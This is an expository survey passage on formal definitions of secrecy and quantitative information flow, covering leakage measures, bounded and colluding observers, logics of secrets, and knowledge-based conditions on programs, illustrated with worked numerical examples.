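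The definition needs no probabilities for the strategies themselves, which helps because nobody could say how likely a Trojan horse is to use one code rather than another. By Halpern and O'Neill's Theorem 6.11, a system satisfies the definition exactly when the observer obtains no evidence about the protected agent's strategy. The definition is also equivalent to probabilistic secrecy of that strategy, in either the synchronous or the run-based form, under every prior in which the two agents choose independently. The definition began as noninterference, but these results show that it also limits what an observer can learn. O'Neill and colleagues based their probabilistic condition for interactive programs on the same definition.

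### One definition for possibility and probability

The possibilistic and probabilistic results resemble each other because both are instances of secrecy for *plausibility measures*. Such a measure assigns a degree of plausibility to each set of points or runs, and the only basic requirement is that a set is at least as plausible as any set it contains. The degrees need not be numbers, and some may be incomparable. If the only degrees are "impossible" and "possible", secrecy is possibilistic. If they are numbers between 0 and 1 that add over disjoint sets, it is probabilistic. A family of probability measures can also be treated as a single plausibility measure, so the definition covers adversarial systems too. Halpern and O'Neill extend their proofs to plausibility measures by replacing addition and multiplication with general operations that obey similar laws. For possibilistic secrecy,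 these are maximum and minimum. They suggest that a coarse scale of "impossible", "possible but very unlikely" and "possible and likely" would be enough to detect the cosmic-ray leak without any arithmetic.

### How much leaks when secrecy is imperfect

Few useful systems meet these conditions exactly, since even a refused password tells the observer something. Halpern and O'Neill suggest relaxing independence by putting a limit on *mutual information*, the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Uncertainty here is Shannon's *entropy*,

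$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s),$$

which is 16 bits for a secret $S$ that is equally likely to be any 16-bit number. The mutual information between $S$ and an output $O$ is $H(S)$ minus the average entropy that remains once $O$ is known.

Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that this can be the wrong quantity to limit. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, works through Smith's comparison of two programs that handle a 16-bit secret. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the secret's last three bits.

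Both programs are deterministic, so their mutual information is just the entropy of the output. Program A prints 1 with probability 7/8 and each of the 8,192 multiples of 8 with probability 1/65,536, which gives

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + 8192\cdot\tfrac{1}{65536}\cdot 16 \approx 2.17 \text{ bits}.$$

Program B leaks 3 bits, so by this measure it is the worse of the two. But program A reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of program B always has 8,192 candidates left. A guess after observing program A succeeds about one time in eight, far more often than the one in 14,600 that an analyst might infer from its 13.83 bits of remaining uncertainty.

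Mestel explains that mutual information can mislead because it is an average. That suits Shannon's original problem of sending many messages over a noisy channel, but a thief who wants a key may need only one lucky observation. Smith instead uses *min-entropy leakage*, the logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises the chance, averaged over the outputs, of guessing the secret in one try. For a deterministic program and a uniform secret, this is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so Program A, with 8,193 outputs, leaks 13 bits and Program B, with 8, leaks 3. The gap grows with the length of the secret. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares the two for a 64-bit secret, with the second program copying the last nine bits. A single guess then succeeds more than one time in eight with the first program, but only once in $2^{55}$ with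 the second.

According to the same work, min-entropy can also give counter-intuitive values. By the rule for counting outputs, a program that tests one guessed password and a program that reveals the secret's last bit both leak exactly 1 bit, since each has two outputs and doubles the chance of guessing the secret in one try. But the password test usually eliminates only one of 65,536 candidates, while the revealed bit always eliminates half of them. Measured by mutual information, the password test leaks about 0.0003 bits and the last-bit program leaks 1.

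The ranking of programs A and B also depends on how many guesses the attacker has.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of guessing in 1 try | about 1/8 | 1/8,192 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of guessing within 8,192 tries | 1/4 | 1 |
| Average number of guesses needed | about 25,100 | about 4,100 |

Which program leaks more depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Program B becomes more dangerous than program A once the attacker has 1,171 tries. A bank that blocks a card after three wrong PINs should worry about programs like A, while someone whose encrypted files have been stolen should worry at least as much about programs like B.

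*G-leakage*, a later generalization that Mestel describes, makes this explicit. A *gain function* $g(w,x)$ states how much an attacker gains from action $w$ if the secret is $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leakage is

$$\mathcal{L}_g = \log_2 \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{\max_w \sum_x p(x \mid y)\,g(w,x)}{\max_w \sum_x p(x)\,g(w,x)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over outputs. The numerator is the best expected gain after seeing output $y$, and the denominator is the best expected gain without it. If an action is a single guess that gains 1 when correct, this is min-entropy leakage. If an action is a list of 8,192 guesses, we get the fourth row of the table.

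The prior matters as much as the attacker's goal. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies to Smith that either of two such programs can leave the attacker needing fewer guesses on average, depending on the distribution of the secret. For example, if the secret is a memory address that is always a multiple of 8, program A reveals it every time and program B reveals nothing. If the address is never a multiple of 8, A reveals nothing and B still leaks information.

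An analyst who knows neither the goal nor the prior can use the worst case. The *capacity* of a system is its largest min-entropy leakage under any prior, and Mestel gives a simple formula for it:

$$\log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x).$$

Under the "miracle" theorem, no gain function can produce a leakage larger than the capacity, whatever the prior. Program B can therefore multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most 8, and program A by at most 8,193. The cosmic-ray system has a capacity of 6.63 bits, compared with 6.64 for a system that always displays the typed word. Capacity is the safest measure, though it assigns program A a high leakage even where the secret can never be a multiple of 8.

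### Leakage from a single output

Min-entropy leakage and g-leakage still average over outputs. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that rare but revealing outputs can then lead to a severe underestimate of the risk. One remedy is *pointwise maximal leakage*, which assigns a separate value to each output. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, define it for an output $y$ as the largest factor by which any attacker's expected gain can grow on seeing $y$, expressed as a logarithm. When the secret and output have finitely many values, this simplifies to

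$$\ell(y) = \log_2 \max_x \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}.$$

Program A leaks 16 bits when it prints the secret and 0.19 bits when it prints 1, while Program B leaks 3 bits every time.

These values also show how the older measures are related. The ordinary average for program A is $\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 16 + \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot 0.19$, or 2.17 bits, which is its mutual information. Averaging the factors themselves and then taking the logarithm gives 13 bits, its min-entropy leakage. The two measures therefore differ only in how much weight they give to the rare, large values. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, prove more generally that a whole family of measures consists of different averages of a single pointwise gain. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a similar family, with a parameter $\alpha$,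 that runs from mutual information at $\alpha = 1$ to maximal leakage, another name for capacity, at $\alpha = \infty$.

Limiting the leakage of every output may be too strict, so a designer might tolerate a large leak if it is rare enough. The obvious rule lets the leakage exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. Saeidian and colleagues show that this rule has a serious flaw, because merging outputs can break it even though merging can only destroy information. In their example, the secret is one of four equally likely values. Two of the outputs each occur with probability 1/20 and reveal the secret completely. The other two each occur with probability 9/20 and raise the probability of any value by a factor of at most 10/9. The factor therefore exceeds 10/9 in only a tenth of runs. If each revealing output is merged with one of the others, two outputs remain, and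 both raise the probability of some value by a factor of 6/5, so the factor exceeds 10/9 in every run.

If Program A printed a random multiple of 8 whenever it would have printed 1, every output would be a multiple of 8 with a one-in-eight chance of being the secret, up from one in 65,536. The altered program would leak 13 bits on every run, whereas the original leaked more than 0.19 bits on only one run in eight. Yet anyone could make this change without knowing the secret.

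Saeidian and colleagues repair the rule by building such alterations into it. For each threshold $\varepsilon$, they take the largest probability of exceeding it after any further processing of the output:

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \sup_Z \Pr\{\ell(Z) > \varepsilon\},$$

where $Z$ ranges over everything that can be computed from the original output, with or without extra randomness. The *envelope* at $\delta$ is the smallest threshold for which this probability is at most $\delta$. No later processing can break a guarantee in this form. The price is that the envelope is generally hard to compute, so the paper also derives upper and lower bounds. For one class of mechanisms, which give the most useful output possible under a strict limit on leakage, the envelope equals the original limit for every $\delta$. Tolerating occasional failures gains nothing there.

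A different problem arises when a monitor must decide during a run whether a program has leaked too much to continue. This requires measuring the leakage of that particular run, and the obvious calculation, which subtracts the observer's entropy after the output from its entropy before, can give a negative number. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) takes an example from earlier work in which a secret is 00 with probability 7/8 and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program prints $a$ if the secret is 00 and $b$ otherwise. An observer who sees $b$ learns that the first bit is 1, but its entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit because it was nearly sure of 00 and now has two equally likely values to choose between. This calculation therefore gives a leakage of −0.33 bits.

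They attribute the problem to the calculation's use of the observer's prior both to choose a guess and to judge how good that guess is. Once the program has printed $b$, the prior is no longer a good standard. They therefore judge both the old and the new guess by the best available information about this run. The old guess, 00, now has no chance of being right, and the new one has a chance of one half, so the leakage is positive.

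Comparisons between systems can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, a health database reports whether it contains a case of a certain disease, and gives the true answer with probability 2/3. The true answer is no, but it reports yes. An observer with no other information would guess yes, with an apparent 2/3 chance of being right. The engineers then add a second step that changes a yes to a no half the time, and it does so in this run. The observer now guesses no, with an apparent 5/9 chance of being right. The extra step has turned a wrong guess into a right one, even though the lower apparent chance makes privacy look better. Averaged over all runs, the step does improve privacy, because the chance of a correct guess falls from 2/3 to 7/12. Soares and colleagues prove that their measure agrees with the usual one on such averages. They also find that further processing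 can increase the leakage within a single run, so a monitor cannot assume that adding noise makes the run it is observing safer.

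## How much may the observer compute, remember and share?

The observer in these definitions draws every conclusion that follows from its information, and it works alone. Real observers compute less, and may share information, forget things or start with false beliefs. Each of these differences can change whether a system counts as keeping its secret.

### Computation

Suppose a sender encrypts numbers from 0 to 54 with a toy version of the RSA cipher. The public key is used to cube the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 55. The message 8 becomes 17, because $8^3 = 512 = 9 \times 55 + 17$. No other number in the range gives 17, so an observer who intercepts 17 counts as knowing the message, even if the divisor were so large that nobody could undo the cubing in practice.

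This is the logical omniscience problem mentioned earlier, and it affects more than ciphers. *Privacy by Design* (2014) gives the example of a hash, a short code computed from a value. An agent who knows the hash would also count as knowing the value, or at least which values are possible.

In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella (2012) separate what an agent's information implies from what the agent can compute. They give each agent $i$ a *knowledge algorithm*, which takes a fact $\varphi$ and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or, if it lacks the resources to decide, "?". Agent $i$ has *algorithmic knowledge* of $\varphi$, written $X_i\varphi$, if the algorithm returns "Yes". The algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when $K_i\varphi$ holds and "No" only when $K_i\varphi$ does not. A secrecy requirement can then use $\neg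 X_i\varphi$ instead of $\neg K_i\varphi$, and Halpern and O'Neill suggest weakening their definitions in this way.

The standard algorithm models an observer that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This observer can split joined messages and decrypt anything for which it has the key, but it cannot break a cipher. The algorithm first uses the keys it has to decrypt messages that may contain more keys, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It then searches everything it can read. Suppose the observer has key $k_1$ and intercepts two messages, one containing $k_2$ encrypted with $k_1$ and the other containing a secret encrypted with $k_2$. The algorithm finds $k_2$ and then the secret. Without $k_1$, it returns "?".

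The Dolev–Yao algorithm can also miss a key that an observer could easily work out. In what Halpern and Pucella call the Duck-Duck-Goose protocol, an agent sends its own key one bit at a time. Anyone who knows the protocol and intercepts the bits has the key, but the algorithm never combines them. Under the ordinary definition of knowledge, this observer is correctly said to know the key. Halpern and Pucella add a check for this protocol to the algorithm, and an analyst can add the ability to factor numbers or guess keys in the same way. But a proof of secrecy then covers only the methods the analyst thought to include.

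*Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) describes an alternative that keeps the ordinary operator $K_i$ but changes which points look the same to the agent. It replaces every ciphertext the agent cannot open with a blank, so two points that differ only in those ciphertexts fall into the same information set. This model can still express what one agent knows about another's knowledge. But the blanks also hide repetition that an observer could see. If a general sends the same order on Monday and Tuesday, and the cipher always encrypts a message the same way, the two ciphertexts visibly match. Pucella mentions a refinement that uses a separate blank for each combination of message and key.

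Cryptographers mostly use a different approach, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s. The observer chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and receives an encryption of one of them. Let $D$ be any algorithm that outputs 0 or 1 and whose running time grows at most polynomially with the key length $n$. It may make random choices. The two encryptions are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every such $D$, the difference

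$$\big|\Pr[D(\mathrm{Enc}(m_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(\mathrm{Enc}(m_1)) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as $n$ grows. Shannon's perfect secrecy requires the difference to be zero for every algorithm, however slow.

The cubing cipher fails this test for any divisor, because the observer can encrypt $m_0$ and compare the result with the ciphertext. A public-key cipher can pass only if it randomizes each encryption.

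Computational indistinguishability, unlike algorithmic knowledge, covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. But it normally depends on the assumption that some problem, such as factoring, is hard. It also does not describe what an observer knows at a particular point, because it concerns a whole family of systems with longer and longer keys. Defining it for a single ciphertext would be difficult, because there is always a fast algorithm that has the right message written into it and prints that message.

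### Memory

In the card game described earlier, secrecy holds at each moment only because the observer forgets the card it glimpsed. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that proofs should assume perfect recall instead of trusting agents to forget important facts when we want them to.

Assuming that the observer remembers everything is the cautious choice, because extra memory can only remove points from its information set. If such an observer cannot rule out a secret, neither can one that sees the same things but forgets some of them.

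The argument does not carry over to rules about what an observer may *learn* at a given time. *Learning is Change in Knowledge* studies systems whose security policy changes while they run, and points out that a program may be secure against an attacker with perfect recall but not against a weaker one. Suppose a user may see the keywords of a classified file until noon, and the program displays them in the morning and again in the afternoon. A user who remembers the first display learns nothing from the second, so the program obeys the policy for that user, but a user who has forgotten the first display learns the keywords in the afternoon, when the policy forbids it. Analysts of such policies therefore have to check forgetful observers too.

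### Clocks and schedules

When programs share a processor, a scheduler decides whose turn it is. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, study this case for programs with perfect recall and a shared clock. If two programs alternate and the protected one goes first, the observer knows at its own first turn that the protected program has already acted. This violates definitions designed for systems without clocks, which require every observation to be compatible with the protected program having done nothing. Van der Meyden and Zhang instead allow the observer to know how many actions the protected program has taken, but not which ones.

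Their main example is a system whose security depends entirely on the schedule. Two programs send messages through a buffer that holds one item. When the operating system gets a turn, it sends any waiting message and clears the buffer. If the buffer is empty, the operating system fills it with its own data, which it may remove on a later turn. A program that tries to write to the buffer gets the reply "full" if a program's message is there, "retry" if the operating system's data is there, and "success" if the buffer is empty. The observer tries to write whenever it gets a turn.

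| Repeating order of turns | Reply to the observer's first attempt | Secure? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected program, observer, system | "Full" if the protected program has just written, "success" if not | No |
| Protected program twice, system twice, observer twice, system twice | "Success" only if the protected program did not write | No |
| Protected program twice, system three times, observer twice, system three times | "Retry" or "success" in either case | Yes |

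In the second schedule, if the protected program has written a message, the system sends it on its first turn and fills the buffer on its second, so the observer always gets "retry". If there was no message, the system fills the buffer on its first turn and may clear it on its second, so the observer may get "success". With a third turn, the system can clear its data in both cases.

None of these schedules depends on what the programs do, so the scheduler itself leaks no information. If the protected program could end its turn early, the scheduler would leak information, because the observer would learn something from being called early. The third schedule is secure only in the possibilistic sense. If the system cleared its data with known probabilities, "success" might be more likely in one case than in the other.

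A system may also rely on the observer not knowing the schedule. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the protected program runs before or after the system. The observer sees the bit the program enters if the program runs first, and the opposite bit if it runs second. The schedule then works like a one-bit key, and an observer who discovers it can work out the input. For such cases, Van der Meyden and Zhang offer a stricter definition, which requires that any other sequence of protected actions of the same length could have produced the same observations under the same schedule.

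### Pooled information

Two observers who each know nothing about a secret may be able to learn it by combining what they see. For example, a dealer can split a secret bit $s$ between Alice and Bob by picking a random bit $a$, then giving $a$ to Alice and $a \oplus s$ to Bob. If $a$ is 0 and $s$ is 1, Alice sees 0, which is compatible with either value of $s$. Bob sees 1, which could mean that $a$ is 0 and $s$ is 1, or that $a$ is 1 and $s$ is 0. Alice's bit rules out the second possibility, so together they know that $s$ is 1.

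*Distributed knowledge* is what a group would know if its members pooled their information in this way. A group $G$ has distributed knowledge of $\varphi$ at $(r,m)$, written $D_G\varphi$, if $\varphi$ holds at every point of

$$\bigcap_{i \in G} \mathcal{K}_i(r,m).$$

We can therefore treat a group as a single observer with this smaller information set and apply the earlier definitions to it. A secret that is safe from a group is also safe from every part of it, but the split bit shows that the converse is false.

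Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012), in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, apply this idea to observers who collude through a channel outside the system. The system cannot block that channel, but it should still protect everyone else. In one of their examples, two observers each act once and then see a bit. The bits are equal if the protected agent did nothing and different if it acted first. Each observer could see a 0 or a 1 in either case, so the system passes a test applied to each observer separately. But by comparing their bits, the observers can tell whether the protected agent acted. This cannot happen in a deterministic system, because an action that changes neither observer's view cannot change the pair of views.

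The timing of sharing also matters. Engelhardt and colleagues define one condition for groups that share their observations after the run and another for groups that share them at every step. Under both conditions, the pooled observations must reveal no more about the actions taken than the members would learn by pooling, in the same way, everything the policy allows them to know.

Suppose one observer presses a button and the other watches a screen that starts at 0. After the press, the screen may change to 1 immediately. If it doesn't, an action by the protected agent may change it later. Neither observer has a clock. If they talk only afterwards, they know that there was one press and that the screen changed from 0 to 1, but not whether the change was immediate or caused by the protected agent. If they are on the phone throughout, they may notice that the screen still shows 0 just after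 the press. If it later changes to 1, they know that the protected agent has acted.

A system can be secure against groups that share information at every step but insecure against groups that talk only afterwards. Constant contact gives a group more information, but it also increases what the group may legitimately know. In another example, two agents each act once, and the policy forbids either to learn anything about the other. One pair of final observations occurs only if the first agent acted before the second. Agents who compare these observations afterwards learn the order, which they could not otherwise have known. Agents in constant contact would know it anyway, so the observations reveal nothing extra to them. If both agents had clocks and perfect recall, this difference would disappear, since they could merge their records by time after the run.

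### Mistaken beliefs

An observer may also start with the wrong probabilities for the secret. This makes no difference under perfect secrecy, where observations leave every prior unchanged, but it matters when information leaks. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider consider a password that is A, B or C. An informant has told the attacker that it is almost certainly A, so the attacker assigns probability 0.98 to A and 0.01 each to B and C. The attacker then tries A.

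If the password is C, the system refuses the guess, and the attacker then gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each. The attacker's entropy rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit even though the attacker is now much closer to the truth, as in the earlier example of a secret that was probably 00.

Clarkson and colleagues measure the change in accuracy instead. If $b(s)$ is the probability the observer gives to the actual secret $s$ beforehand and $b'(s)$ is the probability afterwards, the flow of information is

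$$Q = \log_2 \frac{b'(s)}{b(s)}.$$

| Actual password | Reply to the guess A | Probability given to the actual password | Flow by accuracy | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | From 0.98 to 1 | 0.03 bits | 0.16 bits |
| C | Refused | From 0.01 to 0.5 | 5.64 bits | −0.84 bits |

A refusal can convey 5.64 bits, even though two bits are enough to store the password, because the attacker was badly wrong and correcting a bad error takes a lot of information. If the attacker had given B and C only one chance in a million each, the same refusal would have conveyed nearly 19 bits. The amount has no upper limit unless we also limit how wrong the observer can be, so Clarkson and colleagues require the observer to assign every possible secret some minimum probability.

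The flow can also be negative, which means the observer has been misled. Suppose a program prints a secret bit correctly with probability 0.99 and otherwise prints the opposite. The bit is 0, the observer thinks both values equally likely, and the program prints 1. The observer now gives the true value a probability of only 0.01, so the flow is −5.64 bits. A measure based on uncertainty would instead show a leak of 0.92 bits, because the observer has become more certain.

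The same can happen with a password checker that gives the wrong reply one time in ten. If the password is C and the checker wrongly accepts A, the probability the attacker assigns to C falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. Averaged over both replies, the attacker still gains about 2.3 bits, compared with 5.64 from a reliable checker.

Misleading an observer in this way requires randomness, because deterministic programs cannot produce misinformation (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2009). An observer who knows such a program rules out only the secrets that could not have produced the output. This never rules out the actual secret, so its probability can only rise or stay the same.

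## How are secrets written as formulas and as conditions on programs?

Most definitions so far protect a whole local state, or a part of it that an information function picks out. People more often want to protect a particular fact, such as a PIN or a diagnosis. Halpern and O'Neill's theorems about local facts connect the two by restating secrecy as a limit on which facts about the protected agent an observer can know. Other researchers start from the facts. Logicians write "agent $a$ has the secret $\varphi$" as a formula that can be true at one point and false at another. Researchers who study programs track how each output narrows down the possible secret inputs.

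### A logic of secrets

In the logic of Zuojun Xiong and Thomas Ågotnes, a fact is agent $a$'s secret if $a$ knows it and also knows that nobody else does. Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *A logical perspective on intending to keep a true secret*, give the definition as

$$S_a\varphi := K_a\Big(\varphi \wedge \bigwedge_{b \neq a} \neg K_b\varphi\Big),$$

where the large symbol joins the statements $\neg K_b\varphi$ for all the other agents $b$.

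Without the outer $K_a$, the formula would only require that $a$ alone knows $\varphi$, whether or not $a$ knows that nobody else does. Xiong (2026), in *独知逻辑与秘密逻辑*, calls this weaker condition exclusive knowledge. Suppose a customer sets a PIN at a cash machine and cannot tell whether anyone is watching. If nobody is, the customer has exclusive knowledge of the PIN but does not have a secret.

In Xiong's example, an onlooker sees a customer's PIN without the customer noticing. The PIN is then nobody's secret, because two people know it. But the fact that the onlooker knows the PIN may still be the onlooker's secret.

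The customer, however, believes the PIN is secret and will act accordingly. Aldini and colleagues therefore define what it means to *intend* to keep a secret from someone. The keeper must know the fact, believe that the other person does not, and intend for the fact to stay true and for the other person not to know it. This definition describes only the keeper's state of mind, so the customer can meet it even though the onlooker has seen everything.

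To see which inferences the logic allows, suppose Anna's PIN is 1234, and she knows that Bob has no information about its digits.

| Inference | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both secrets, so is "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" | Yes | Anyone who knew the combination would know each part |
| If "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" is a secret, so is $\varphi$ | No | "It is Monday and the PIN is 1234" is Anna's secret, but Bob knows it is Monday |
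| If $\varphi$ is a secret, so is everything that follows from it | No | "The PIN has four digits" follows from "the PIN is 1234", and Bob knows it |
| If $\varphi$ and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" are both secrets, so is $\psi$ | Yes | Anyone who knew $\psi$ would know "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" |
| If $\varphi$ is a secret, it is also a secret that $\varphi$ is a secret | Yes | Bob cannot know that Anna has this secret without knowing $\varphi$ |
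| If "$a$ knows $\varphi$" is $a$'s secret, so is $\varphi$ | No | The onlooker's knowledge is a secret, but the customer knows the PIN too |

A consequence of a secret is not always a secret, but secrets do obey a weaker rule that Xiong and Ågotnes call *interpolation*. If a statement follows from one secret and implies another, it is also a secret. For example, if "the PIN is 1234" and "the PIN begins with 1" are both Anna's secrets, then so is "the PIN begins with 12". Anna knows it because it follows from the full PIN. Bob cannot know it, because he could then infer the first digit.

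The formula applies to a single moment, while total secrecy applies to a whole system. In a two-agent system with total secrecy, the observer never knows any nontrivial fact local to the protected agent. The protected agent knows this, so every such fact is its secret whenever the fact is true. The converse fails because a fact can be secret at one point and known to everyone at the next.

### Secrets marked on a simplicial complex

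Under this definition, if Anna knows that nobody else knows what she ate for breakfast, her breakfast is as much a secret as her PIN. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes facts that others happen not to know from facts that an agent's local state marks as secret.

A *simplicial complex* is a structure built from points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. In Wang's models, each possible local state of an agent is a point. Each global state is a shape that joins one point for each agent, so it is a line for two agents and a triangle for three. An agent cannot tell apart two shapes that share its point, so the shapes that meet at a point form an information set.

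So far, the model expresses the usual notion of knowledge geometrically. Wang then attaches to each dot a list of sets of global states. Agent $a$ has the secret $\varphi$ if $a$ knows $\varphi$ and the set of all global states where $\varphi$ is true is on the list at the dot for $a$'s current local state. A set can be on the list only if no other agent ever knows, while $a$ is in that local state, that the actual global state belongs to the set.

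Wang's running example has two agents with three local states each, and all nine combinations are possible. A statement $p$ is true in four of them.

| | $b$ in state $w_1$ | $b$ in state $w_2$ | $b$ in state $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ in state $u_0$ | $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| $a$ in state $u_1$ | $p$ | not $p$ | not $p$ |
| $a$ in state $u_2$ | not $p$ | not $p$ | not $p$ |

Agent $a$ knows $p$ in state $u_0$. Agent $b$ never knows $p$, because each column contains a cell where $p$ is false. Under Xiong and Ågotnes's definition, this is enough to make $p$ a secret of $a$ in $u_0$. Under Wang's definition, the list at $u_0$ must also include this set of four cells.

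The lists invalidate some of the inferences in the earlier table. "$p$ is $a$'s secret" is true only in the three cells of the top row. If the list at $u_0$ does not include that set of cells, it is not a secret that $p$ is a secret. The list can also include the set formed by the top two rows and the set formed by the top and bottom rows, but not the top row alone. The agent then has two secrets whose conjunction is not a secret.

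Wang proves that an agent with a secret always knows that the others do not know it. Every secret in this logic is therefore also a secret in Xiong and Ågotnes's sense, and the lists only select some of those secrets. (Wang quotes the earlier definition without its outer $K_a$, and that version defines exclusive knowledge.) This result depends little on the geometry, since we could attach the same lists to local states in the runs-and-systems framework. The lists also cannot serve as a security policy, because a system must be able to violate a policy, and Wang's condition on the lists excludes any model in which another agent learns a listed fact.

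### Listing what must stay possible

A system can violate the policy-based secrecy of Biskup and Tadros, in which the observer $i$ must always consider possible at least one state from each set that the protected agent $j$ lists. Formally, each item $I$ on the list is a set of $j$'s information sets, and for every point $(r,m)$ and every item on the list there,

$$\mathcal{K}_i(r,m) \cap \bigcup_{S \in I} S \neq \emptyset.$$

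Suppose a database records whether each of two statements, $a$ and $b$, is true. Its state is "neither", "only $a$", "only $b$" or "both". The observer asks whether $a$ is true and receives a truthful answer. Whether the answer is a breach depends on the policy.

| What must remain possible | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| "Only $a$", and also "only $b$" | Violated | Violated |
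| At least one of "only $a$" and "only $b$" | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| At least one of "only $a$" and "only $b$", and also "both" | Satisfied | Violated |

The policy in the middle row prevents the observer from ever knowing that the two statements have the same truth value, but it lets the observer learn whether $a$ is true.

To protect a named fact $\psi$, the agent lists the set of its states in which $\psi$ is false. The policy then requires $\neg K_i\psi$ at every point. This protects $\psi$ only when $\psi$ is true, so the observer may learn that $\psi$ is false. Total $f$-secrecy, where $f$ returns the truth value of $\psi$, would forbid that too.

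In these terms, total $f$-secrecy uses the same list of non-overlapping items at every point. C-secrecy uses a list that may change from point to point, and each item contains a single state.

Biskup and Tadros also show that a database cannot enforce such a policy just by checking what its answers imply. In the earlier example of a database that protects two statements, if the database refused the second question only when $a$ is true, the refusal would reveal $a$, even though the log of answers would contain only "$a$ or $b$", which does not imply $a$.

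### What a program's outputs reveal

For programs, researchers usually define the observer's knowledge as the set of secret inputs that are compatible with the outputs so far:

$$k(o_1,\ldots,o_n) = \{s : \text{on input } s, \text{ the program's outputs begin with } o_1,\ldots,o_n\}.$$

An attacker's knowledge can be represented as the set of secret inputs consistent with what the attacker has observed, so a smaller set means more knowledge. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) defines a program as secure if this set shrinks only when the program reaches an instruction that deliberately releases information. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) expresses a similar condition as a formula about what the attacker knows.

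The following program has a secret input $s$ between 0 and 7, and only its first line has permission to release information.

```
release s mod 2
output 9
output 1 if s > 3, otherwise 0
```

If $s$ is 6, the observer's knowledge changes as follows.

| Line | Observer sees | Inputs still possible | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | Yes, this is a release |
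| 2 | 9 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | Yes, nothing changes |
| 3 | 1 | 4, 6 | No |

The third line makes the program insecure. If it printed $s^2 \bmod 4$ instead, the program would be secure. That value is 0 when $s$ is even and 1 when $s$ is odd, so the observer would learn only what the first line has already released.

Gradual release limits when the set shrinks but not by how much, so it would also accept a first line that released all of $s$. *VERONICA* (2020), a verification method for concurrent programs, also requires each release to obey a user-supplied policy.

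When a program may run forever, an output can rule out the inputs on which the program would have got stuck before producing it. Many definitions ignore this kind of leak because it is hard to prevent. To do so, *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (2020) uses a second set, called *progress knowledge*, which contains the inputs that are compatible with the outputs so far and with at least one more output arriving. An output then counts as a leak only if it rules out inputs in this second set.

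This can hide a serious leak. Suppose a program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, but gets stuck just before printing $s$. Each number rules out one value of $s$, but only through the fact that another output arrived, so the program passes the test. An observer who sees the numbers stop at 41 and waits long enough can guess that $s$ is 42.

A security definition based on knowledge sets can also reject harmless programs. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* gives the example of a program that reads a public memory location and writes the same contents back. If memory can hold functions, including ones that never finish, this program counts as insecure under the definition, because the definition assumes that "looks the same to the observer" is an equivalence relation, which is no longer true.

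### Randomized response and a corrected theorem

Naumann applies knowledge sets to a survey with a sensitive yes-or-no question. The program receives the respondent's answer $p$ and two random bits, $r_1$ and $r_2$. If $r_1$ is 1, it publishes $p$, and otherwise it publishes $r_2$. When it publishes 1, four of the eight combinations $(r_1, r_2, p)$ are still possible: $(1,0,1)$, $(1,1,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. In one of them $p$ is 0, so the respondent can deny having answered yes.

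The program is supposed to reveal something about the answers, so we cannot require that the observer's set never shrink. Naumann's policy allows the observer to learn both random bits, and to learn $p$ only if $r_1$ is 1. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that someone who had learned exactly this much would still consider possible. If $k$ is the observer's knowledge after the output and $k_\rightarrow$ is the progress knowledge just before it, the output is secure if

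$$k \supseteq k_\rightarrow \cap R.$$

The output must not rule out any input that the progress knowledge and the policy both leave open. For example, if the actual inputs are $(0,1,0)$, then $R$ contains $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. The program publishes 1, which leaves four possible combinations, including these two. A faulty program that always published $p$ would publish 0 here, which would rule out $(0,1,1)$ and violate the condition.

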